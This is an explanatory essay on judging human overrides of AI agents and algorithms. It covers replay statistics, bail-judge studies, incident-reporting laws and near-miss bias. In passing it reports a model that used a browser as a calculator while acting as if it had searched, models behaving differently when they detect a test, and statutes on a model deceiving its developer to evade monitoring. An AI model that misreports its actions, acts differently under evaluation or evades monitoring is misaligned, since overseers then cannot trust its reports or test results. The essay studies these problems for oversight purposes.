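
Suppose an operator stopped an agent that was about to delete a folder, and reviewers replay the case n times without any harm. If each replay has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty clean replays therefore leave open a risk of up to 5%, ten times the 0.5% threshold. To bring the upper bound down to 0.5%, reviewers need about 600. The last column below shows how easily an agent with a 2% risk, four times the threshold, could pass each test:

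| Replays, all clean | 95% upper bound on the risk | Chance of this result if the true risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | Less than 0.001% |

If one of the 600 replays causes harm, the upper bound rises to about 0.8%, and reviewers would need about 950 replays in total, with no second harm, to bring it back to 0.5%. Showing that an agent was dangerous takes far fewer replays, since two harms in 60 are enough to conclude, with the same 95% confidence, that the risk was above 0.5%.

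Recent studies use much smaller samples because they address a different question. Shen and colleagues ran an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, but spread them over many points and scheduled only 8 to 32 for most of them. That was enough to find where a coding agent's chance of success collapsed. They treated a run as lost once the upper bound on its chance of success fell below 15%. A 15% upper bound on the chance of *harm* would be too loose for an operator with a threshold of 0.5%.

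Even 600 clean replays don't show that the operator was wrong. They estimate the risk given everything on the machine, including files the operator never saw. The true risk might have been only 0.1% because a backup existed that the agent would always have checked for. But if warnings like the one on the operator's screen were followed by damage 2% of the time, stopping the agent was justified.

Replays from a random start can show how often the agent would have done harm, but not what it would have done on that occasion. To establish that, the system would have to reproduce the random choices the agent was about to make. This is sometimes possible, but it would give the reviewer another single outcome to be biased by, and the risk of harm is more useful for judging the operator.

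### When the replay differs from the original

The 3/n rule assumes that every replay starts from the situation the agent was actually in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states from an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. For simplicity, they replaced the language model with a fixed program. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

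The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, the differences disappeared. So reviewers can't take agreement among replays as proof that the replays match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by replay to measure and report how well an unaltered replay reproduces the original run. The task's final score never changed in their test, so such differences may not always matter. But nobody has yet measured their effect on an agent driven by a model.

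Other researchers have also had trouble reconstructing runs. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94, because the others printed values that changed each time. *Lost in Recovery (2026)* studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, where small differences in timing can make a replay diverge from the original run, and allowed up to three attempts at each reconstruction. *SPROUT (2026)* avoids much of the problem by forbidding the agent to leave programs running in the background, so that everything that persists between steps is on disk. An organisation could impose the same rule on agents whose overrides it expects to review, though this would limit what the agents can do.

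Outside services are harder to reproduce than an agent's files, because restoring the files doesn't restore a bank's records or a customer's inbox. The method in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) generates counterfactuals for agents that control other systems. It can model the agent's random choices exactly but can only approximate the environment. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that rebuilding the outside world exactly may be infeasible, but letting the agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

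The usual compromise is to fake the outside services. *Screen Before You Serve (2026)*, which tested customer-service agents, used invented responses for any tool that changes something, and acknowledges that it did not test side effects or the behaviour of the real systems. These are often what worried the operator. If the operator stopped a refund because the payment system sometimes pays twice, a fake system that always pays once will make the stop look pointless. *EvalDetectBench (2026)* replayed agents' conversations with no working tools at all, because the users' own computers were unavailable. Such a replay can show what an agent would say next, but not what its actions would do.

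Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then compared real and simulated continuations and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra help, the rate was only 11.6%. But a plausible response can still differ from what the real server would have sent, and with a rare failure that difference may be all that matters.

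The model may also no longer be available. Many agents run on a model that a company hosts on its own servers, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for these. If the company has retired the model by the time of the review, replaying the case with its successor tests a different agent. Rerunning an old disengagement on new driving software has the same problem. Operators who use a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy. Williams and colleagues found that private records of real use gave the best predictions, but only developers have those records, which puts outside reviewers at a further disadvantage.

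Replays can be badly wrong even when the developer runs them. Williams and colleagues regenerated responses in real conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the replay environment didn't match the real one. If replays understated the risk of a deletion by the same factor, a true risk of 2% would look like 0.1%, and more than half the time none of the 600 replays would show a deletion. The 3/n rule doesn't account for this kind of error because it covers only chance variation in sampling.

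An agent may also behave differently because it detects a test. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a model that read finished transcripts labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replays of real conversations was close to the rate for the real conversations themselves, which favours replaying the original case over staging a similar one. But an agent might still recognise a replay if a tool is missing or the payment system never fails, and if it then behaves more carefully, the override will look unneeded. Reviewers could run the same kind of detector on their replays and on the original log, and distrust the replays if it can tell them apart. A low detection rate would be less conclusive, because the agent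 may notice clues that the detector misses.

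## Measuring overrides across many cases

Reviewers can restart a software agent to see what would have happened without an override, but when a judge detains someone before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released. Because a court makes thousands of these decisions, statisticians can still estimate how often overrides help without knowing what would have happened in any particular case.

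Luck mostly averages out over many cases, but the problem of selective labels remains. The court learns only how released defendants behave, and judges presumably try to release the safer ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm. From the raw record alone, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all the detained defendants would have caused trouble, to 98%, if none would have.

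### Comparing strict judges with lenient ones

The judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. In each of 37,855 cases, an algorithm recommended release or detention, based on the risk that the defendant would be arrested again or miss court (together called misconduct). The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges largely at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants.

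Angelova and colleagues first estimate how many defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. Suppose 12% of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 70% of defendants, 13% under judges who release 80%, and 14% under judges who release 90%. Extending this line to a judge who releases everyone gives 15%, or 150 of every 1,000 defendants. A judge who released 700 of those 1,000 would see 84 cases of misconduct, so about 66 of the 300 detained defendants would also have committed misconduct if released, though nobody can tell which ones.

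In the real data, the line reached 14.7% at a release rate of 100%. It didn't have to extend far, because some judges released more than 95% of defendants.

The researchers then repeat the calculation for defendants whose risk scores fall below a given cutoff. This gives the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the court had used the algorithm to release exactly those people. For everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, the rate was 13.8%. Varying the cutoff gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.

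Finally, the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge may override the algorithm just to be more lenient. If that judge ranks defendants by risk in the same way as the algorithm, the two will have the same misconduct rate once they release the same share of people. Any remaining difference reflects how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones (sensitivity, in signal detection theory) rather than how lenient the judge is (the criterion). The researchers also correct for chance, since some of the 62 judges will look unusually good or bad by luck.

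The method relies on three main assumptions. The first is that the assignment of judges was close to random, and the judges' caseloads did look alike on every recorded characteristic. The second is that the line can be extended to full release without bending sharply. The third is that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. Unlike many studies that compare judges, the method does not assume that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct.

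### Nine judges in ten did worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points. If the court released 830 of 1,000 defendants, roughly the real share, there would be about 132 cases of misconduct under the judges and 112 under the algorithm. Choosing the 830 by lottery would lead to about 122.

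The comparison with a lottery is the most striking result but also the least secure. The main estimate is that 69% of judges did worse than random choice, but this share ranges from 20% to 92% under other reasonable ways of drawing the line or defining misconduct. The share who did worse than the algorithm stays between 76% and 98%, so it is much safer to conclude that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm. The figures also imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those released, which would mean that judges detained the less risky group. But the two groups would be equally risky if the estimate of 14.7% for misconduct under full release were just 1.2 points too low, and that estimate has a standard error of 1.0 points.

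The other 10% did better than the algorithm. To find out what set them apart, the researchers had to classify individual judges, which is harder than estimating a share. They put a judge in the high-skill group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This threshold is generous, and the group handled about a fifth of the cases, so it probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. Still, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

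The high-skill judges did not override less often than the others. The two groups had similar experience and politics and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. The main difference seems to be how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and the predicted decisions of both groups would have led to almost the same misconduct rates. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the other judges' were worse.

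Some of what the low-skill judges added was noise. They were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct well. They also reacted strongly to bad outcomes in unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate barely changed, although the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race.

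The differences between judges also lasted, which would not happen if they were due to luck. When a judge's misconduct rate was predicted from the first half of their cases to be 1 point worse than the algorithm's, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

### Giving the AI's advice at random

Courts can also create the comparison deliberately. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that comes with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases, but made the final decision in every case.

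In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the trial to work out what such an experiment can establish. They count cash bail as correct if the person would have offended without it, and release as correct otherwise. This is close to asking whether an intervention was needed.

Imagine 1,000 cases in which the judge doesn't see the recommendation and 1,000 in which the judge does. In the first group, the judge releases 700 people without a deposit, of whom 150 offend and 550 do not. In the second, the judge releases 720, of whom 140 offend and 580 do not. Wrongful releases have fallen by 10, which anyone can count. Unneeded bail is harder to count, because nobody knows how the people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But since chance formed the two groups, they should contain about the same number of people who would not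 offend. Call this number N. Without the recommendation, N − 550 of them faced unneeded bail, and with it N − 580 did. The difference is

(N − 550) − (N − 580) = 30,

whatever N is. The trial therefore reveals exactly how much the advice changed the judge's error rate, apart from chance variation, even though the error rate itself stays unknown.

Nothing cancels so neatly when the question is how the AI would have done *alone*, because the trial has no group in which it decided. Researchers can still work out its recommendation in every case and look at where it differs from the judge's decision. These figures are invented:

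| AI's recommendation | Cases | Behaviour without bail | Change in errors if the court followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's decision | 700 | Doesn't affect the comparison | 0 |
| Bail, but the judge released the person | 220 | 50 offended, 170 did not | 120 more |
| Release, but the judge required bail | 80 | Unknown | Between 80 fewer and 80 more |

In the second row, following the AI would have prevented 50 wrongful releases but added 170 unneeded bail decisions. In the third row, the AI could have been right about all of the people, none of them, or any number in between. In total, the AI alone would have made between 40 and 200 more errors than the judge, so the judge did better even though the exact difference is unknown. The range is narrow when the AI rarely recommends release in cases where the judge required bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it further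 by combining information from both halves of the trial.

In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's decisions were not significantly better. There was no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly, either when it was for bail or when it was for release. The algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unneeded bail than the judge, with no clear difference in wrongful releases. The judge was clearly better than the algorithm if unneeded bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Neither was clearly better at the lower ratios tested.

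This result and the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, could both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County algorithm's recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend bail too often because its cutoff is too low. The two studies also involved different algorithms, and the Dane County trial included only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

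Ben-Michael and colleagues call their results an illustration because they had only about 40% of the trial's cases. Their method can also evaluate an AI that has never been used, if it can make recommendations from the old case files. They tried this with Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

The exact comparison assumes that seeing the advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. The judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases, and a judge who gets advice half the time may mostly ignore it to treat everyone consistently. The trial would then underestimate the effect of giving advice in every case. If a judge instead tires of frequent high-risk warnings, the trial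 would overestimate that effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such spillovers less likely, and they cite an earlier test that found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect an effect that depends on the overall share of cases with advice. Their own evidence comes from simulated judges, so it shows only that the problem is possible. They suggest giving some judges the advice in every case and others in none, which requires a court with many judges.

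### Ignoring overrides at random

A company can also randomize whether overrides take effect. George Mason University's *Algorithmic workplace* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported in 2020. An American car parts retailer used an AI tool to flag poorly selling products for removal from its stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept the products on the shelves. Over 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

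Honouring the overrides reduced profits by 5.77% overall, but raised them by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are not new. Kesavan and Kushwaha think the tool did poorly with new products because those products had no sales history, while the buyers could ask their contacts at suppliers how a part was selling. As with the high-skill judges, people seem to have added value where they had relevant information that the machine lacked. A manager who saw only the overall loss might have abolished all overrides and lost the gains on new products.

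What people are allowed to override also matters. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a later field experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm made the final calculation. Their changes raised profits by 4.92% on average.

A retailer can ignore overrides at random because a badly stocked shelf does little harm, but it would be wrong to ignore a safety driver's braking at random. Where harm could be serious, it is more acceptable to vary the advice, as in Dane County, or to compare people who already differ in how often they intervene.

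### From averages to single overrides

None of these methods can show whether a particular override was right. A judge whose overrides do more harm than good on average has probably still made many good ones. The buyers' 23% gain doesn't show that most of their overrides on new products helped, because a few very profitable parts could outweigh many small losses.

The averages still give someone reviewing a single case a starting point that doesn't depend on how the case ended. A reviewer could begin by presuming that a buyer's override was sensible for a new product and doubtful for an old one, then adjust for what the buyer knew. Averages also show who should have the power to override and in what kinds of case, which can't be determined from a single case.

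Rating one person takes a lot of data. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had about 610 cases each and released the defendant in about 500 of them. With a misconduct rate of 15.9%, each judge's rate has a margin of error from chance alone of about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the average gap between judges and algorithm. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are mostly too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performed. A court that used them to discipline judges would punish some for results that were due to chance.

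Rare harms require even more cases. An organisation needs about 4,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. Few hospitals see that many similar overrides of one AI tool before the vendor updates it. Pooling different kinds of case enlarges the sample but can hide the most useful finding, as it would have with the car parts.

Software agents may produce enough cases within weeks. Suppose a company assigns agents' actions at random to two operators, 10,000 each. The cautious operator stops 1,000 of them, and 50 of the rest cause harm. The other operator stops 400, and 90 of the rest cause harm. At the earlier costs of 5 for a stop and 1,000 for a harm, the cautious operator's 600 extra stops cost 3,000, and the 40 fewer harms save 40,000. The company learns this without simulating any stopped actions or letting through any that an operator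 wanted to stop. The comparison could also help supervisors who would otherwise never learn whether their caution was worthwhile.

Another objection is that these studies count only recorded outcomes. A judge may release a somewhat risky defendant because that person cares for a small child, and the decision will count as a poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also checked whether the judges might just have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. They found that 76% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they counted only missed court dates, 94% when they counted only violent crime, and 91% when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, because the high-skill judges tended to do better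 on both.

These checks make it unlikely that different priorities explain the whole result, but they can't test for an aim that the data don't reflect. The records also count arrests rather than crimes, so they partly reflect where the police patrol. In other settings, such as sentencing, the law gives judges several aims, so a comparison based on reoffending alone would be much less fair.

Judges may also want to avoid public blame, which an algorithm's recommendation can make more or less likely. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* finds that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant out of fear of criticism will look like a bad predictor in the statistics, but training in risk assessment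 would not solve the problem.

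## How incident reviews can learn from overrides

Statistics can show whether overrides help on average, but most organisations have only a few dozen incident reviews to learn from. What they learn depends on which events they choose to review, and they usually choose ones that ended in harm.

In the earlier example of an agent's 1,000 actions, ten of the 100 stops were needed, and five of the uninterrupted actions caused harm. A board that meets only after harm will examine only those five. A stop would have helped each time, so the board will find reasons to stop the agent more often and none to stop it less. It will not examine the 90 unnecessary stops or the ten harmful actions that operators caught. Those ten could show which warnings work.

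### What companies must report

Laws on AI incidents mostly select cases in the same way. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
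- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If an engineer shuts down a runaway model before it hurts anyone, the event is therefore not a reportable loss of control. If the model was also deceiving its developer, the fourth rule may apply, and the company would then have to report the event even though no one was hurt.

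New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that gave the act its present form, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of incident. It gives the developer only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred.

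The EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which also covers less powerful systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Such a breach can occur without any injury, for example when a recruitment tool excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Providers must normally report within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU has postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect on those systems before then.

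The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that providers need not report incidents that fall short of "serious". It counts an AI's malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and it leaves out harm due to unexpected errors by users. Applied to overrides, this seems to give the following results:

| Event | Must the provider report it? |
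|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes, and the AI causes serious harm | Yes |
| A person overrides the AI and prevents serious harm | No |
| A person overrides an AI that would have done no harm, and nothing happens | No |
| A person mistakenly overrides a sound AI, and this causes serious harm | Probably not |

The Commission favours such narrow rules because it worries that a wider duty would flood authorities with reports that need no action. That is a good reason to limit what organisations must report to a government, but a weak reason for a hospital or software company to limit what it examines itself. An organisation that builds its review process around the legal duty will have the gaps shown in the table.

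### Near misses that look like successes

Aviation has long collected reports of events that ended well. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report close calls to a confidential system run by NASA, and the American regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Such systems still miss a lot. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), Tjerk van der Schaaf explained why many types of near miss go unreported. Peter Madsen, who studied near misses at airlines, told Newswise that those considered benign might be "slipping through the cracks". He recommended that airlines report a wider range of near misses and pay particular attention to events that were once unacceptable but are now so common that they seem normal.

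In hospitals, too, clinicians who catch an error often fix it and tell nobody, partly because such errors are so common and partly because they fear the consequences. Some who report an error never hear back from management. A nurse who rejects an AI's wrong dose could easily correct it without telling anyone, and the next nurse would then be given the same wrong recommendation.

Collecting near misses doesn't help much if reviewers treat them as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. This is another example of outcome bias, because participants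 judged the manager largely by the outcome and gave little weight to the luck behind it.

In further experiments, people who had learned of near misses chose riskier options than people who had not. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the near misses made the situation *feel* safer without necessarily changing anyone's calculation of the odds. According to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people underestimate future dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American workplace health association AIHA, explains the three researchers' distinction between a "resilient" near miss, in which good work prevented the accident, and a "vulnerable" one, in which luck did. These are mostly two ways of seeing the same event.

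When an operator stops an agent from deleting a customer's files, the team can conclude that supervision works or that the agent tries to delete customers' files. Both are true, and it matters which one the team acts on. In the example of 1,000 actions, the operators missed one harmful action for every two they caught. A manager who takes the catches as proof of safety and gives each operator twice as many agents to watch is making the riskier choice that Dillon and Tinsley observed.

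People can learn to read near misses more critically. In later experiments, business students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more closely when messages stressed accountability, the importance of the project and caution about risk. A review form could encourage similar scrutiny with a question about what would have happened if the operator had looked away for ten seconds.

### California stops counting disengagements

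From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took over. The rule was unusual because it covered overrides whether or not anyone got hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the last figures under the old system in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). In April the department adopted new rules, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect at once and others follow in stages.

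The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report a takeover only when the driver is responding to a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department wanted data on actual performance, without the routine and precautionary takeovers that filled the old reports.

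Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed all 14,778 disengagement reports filed with the California DMV in 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Each company used its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases in which nothing bad would have followed, which comes close to reporting only needed overrides. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Ranking the companies by these counts mostly compares their reporting habits, and the DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

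The descriptions were also poor. Khan and colleagues write that testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of reports. This figure reflects the number of different wordings, 238 in 2022 and 304 in 2023, rather than the share of reports that were clear. On average, companies used each wording about 27 times. Repetition can be legitimate when the same fault recurs, but a reviewer can't learn from a stock phrase what one driver saw at one crossing. Earlier reports were even worse. Researchers studying 2014 to 2018 had to discard about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements because two companies had described every human takeover as "operator takeover".

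Publishing disengagement counts may also have discouraged caution. People initiated 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, and companies had told safety drivers to take over if they had any doubt. A company whose drivers followed this policy would look worse in the newspapers than one whose drivers waited to see what the car would do.

The case against the change is that precautionary takeovers show where people felt risk. Imagine a junction where a cycle lane crosses a slip road, and safety drivers take over there 100 times a year because the car doesn't slow for cyclists until late. If there would be a 2% chance of a collision each time without a takeover, the drivers are right to act, and the company can expect about two collisions a year there once it removes them. California requires companies to test with a safety driver before they test without one, and a regulator deciding whether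 a company is ready to make that change would want to know about such a junction.

Whether the new rule covers the junction case depends on what counts as a malfunction. The car's sensors and computers may be working as designed, but the design may be bad at judging cyclists. Design limits are the usual cause of disengagements. An analysis of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, which Khan and colleagues summarise, attributed 69% to the limits of the software and sensors and only 14% to faults. In their own data, the largest category was wrong predictions of other road users' behaviour. If companies read "malfunction or degradation" narrowly, most takeovers that reveal a weakness in the software will disappear from the public record.

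Another new measure fills part of the gap. As proposed in February, it requires companies to report hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means a deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 m/s. This selects events by what the car did, regardless of harm. But it leaves out slower city streets, where many pedestrians cross, and cases where a driver notices the cyclist early and slows gently, without reaching 5 m/s².

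A driver's sense of risk can be wrong, and drivers also take over out of courtesy or because a manoeuvre feels odd. But 100 takeovers at one junction are a good reason to simulate what the car would have done there. California was probably right to abolish the annual count, but it could have replaced it with better descriptions of the same events. Khan and colleagues had proposed a standard list of causes, with details of the location, weather and traffic. Companies could submit such reports confidentially, as pilots do, so that a cautious driver wouldn't hurt the company's reputation. Companies can already keep these records for their own reviews.

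### Which remedies reduce the biases

Once an organisation has chosen its cases, reviewers still have to judge them fairly. In experiments by Fischhoff and by Kamin and Rachlinski, telling people to ignore the result or warning them about hindsight made little or no difference. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, even people who said that results should not count showed outcome bias.

Hiding the result should work much better, because a reviewer can't be influenced by something they don't know. Plaum and colleagues' figures for Dutch doctors suggest that hiding a bad result would have changed the verdict of about 40 doctors in every 100 in the abdominal pain case, but only about three in the chest pain case, where the care was poor.

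Reviewers may still guess the outcome when it is removed from the file. If a board receives only cases that ended badly, it already knows how each one ended, so it needs some uneventful cases as well. With the agent's 1,000 actions, it could review all five harms, 20 of the stops chosen at random, and 20 uninterrupted actions that caused no harm. A reviewer who opens a file in which the operator let the agent continue then knows only that one in five such files ended in harm. That figure reflects how the board picked its files and is not an estimate of the agent's risk, which was 0.56% for uninterrupted actions. Mixing the files also lets the board see the stops that prevented harm and the unneeded stops, which a harm-only review leaves out. If everyone at the site already knows what happened, reviewers from another site can take the case.

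When a reviewer already knows the result, arguing for other outcomes can reduce hindsight bias. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct. Fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might have been right. But asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed two. They probably struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable. A review form should therefore ask for only two alternatives.

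Training is less certain to help. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2015 that a single session of computer games with personal feedback reduced six biases by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% up to three months later. However, the six did not include outcome bias or hindsight bias.

The remaining remedy is to hold people to account for how they reached a judgement instead of how things turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, they must not know what the audience wants to hear, and the audience needs to care about the process. If people don't know how to make a decision well, pressure may only make them try harder without deciding any better.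 These conditions apply to reviewers as well as operators, and the second is not met when a reviewer expects the chief executive to demand a culprit.

In the mock malpractice case described earlier, fewer participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan twice. This suggests that people judging someone else's decision can take process into account, though these participants could credit the extra care only because the file mentioned it. Most of this evidence comes from written cases and experiments with students, so nobody knows how large the effects would be on a review board judging overrides of AI. Still, sealing the result has the strongest argument behind it and takes little effort, so it seems sensible to build the review around it.

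### One override under review

A hypothetical insurer uses a software agent to move its claims records to a new database. At 14:02, the agent is about to overwrite a table of claims, and an operator stops it. The numbers are invented, on the same scale as before.

**Sealing the result.** Before engineers change anything, someone who will not judge the case saves the logs, a recording of the operator's screen and the agent's state. After a serious incident, the EU similarly requires providers to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts changes to log files and settings as such alterations. The same person asks the operator for a written account that afternoon, if possible before the operator learns what followed. The reviewers receive a file that ends at 14:02, which leaves out the result.

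**The reviewers reconstruct what the operator could see.** The screen recording shows that the operator was watching six agents and that a yellow warning, "overwrites existing table", had been on the screen for nine seconds. The operator writes that a colleague had emailed that morning to say the nightly backup had failed. The reviewers find the email, which the operator had opened at 09:15. The console has no pause button, so the operator had to choose between killing the job and letting it run.

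**Estimating the risk.** Operators had let the agent continue after 240 earlier warnings of this kind, and records were permanently lost in three of those cases, or 1.25%. With so few losses, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The 1.25% figure is also probably too low for this case, because operators had stopped the earlier attempts that looked worst and because this time the backup had failed. Working separately, each of the three reviewers writes down two ways the next few minutes could have gone, and then a risk estimate. Their estimates are 1.5%, 2% and 4%.

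**Compare it with the threshold.** Losing the table would do 1,000 units of harm, and a stop costs 5. Stopping in the middle of a transfer can also jam the payment system, at a cost of 40, and this had happened after two of the 20 earlier stops. The threshold is therefore

(5 + 0.1 × 40)/1,000 = 0.9%.

All three estimates are above the threshold, so the reviewers record that the override was justified. Even a reviewer who gave no weight to the email would agree, because 1.25% is also above the threshold. The verdict could still be wrong, since the true rate could be as low as 0.3%. But in that case, the average loss from stopping the agent would have been only 6 units higher than from letting it run, which is hardly grounds for discipline.

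**Opening the result.** The stop jammed the payment system, and 300 customers received their money a day late. Engineers then replayed the agent 200 times from its saved state, and it never lost a record because it always made its own copy of the table first. The operator had no way of seeing this. A board that had started from these facts would very likely have criticised the operator for delaying 300 payments to prevent a loss that was never going to happen.

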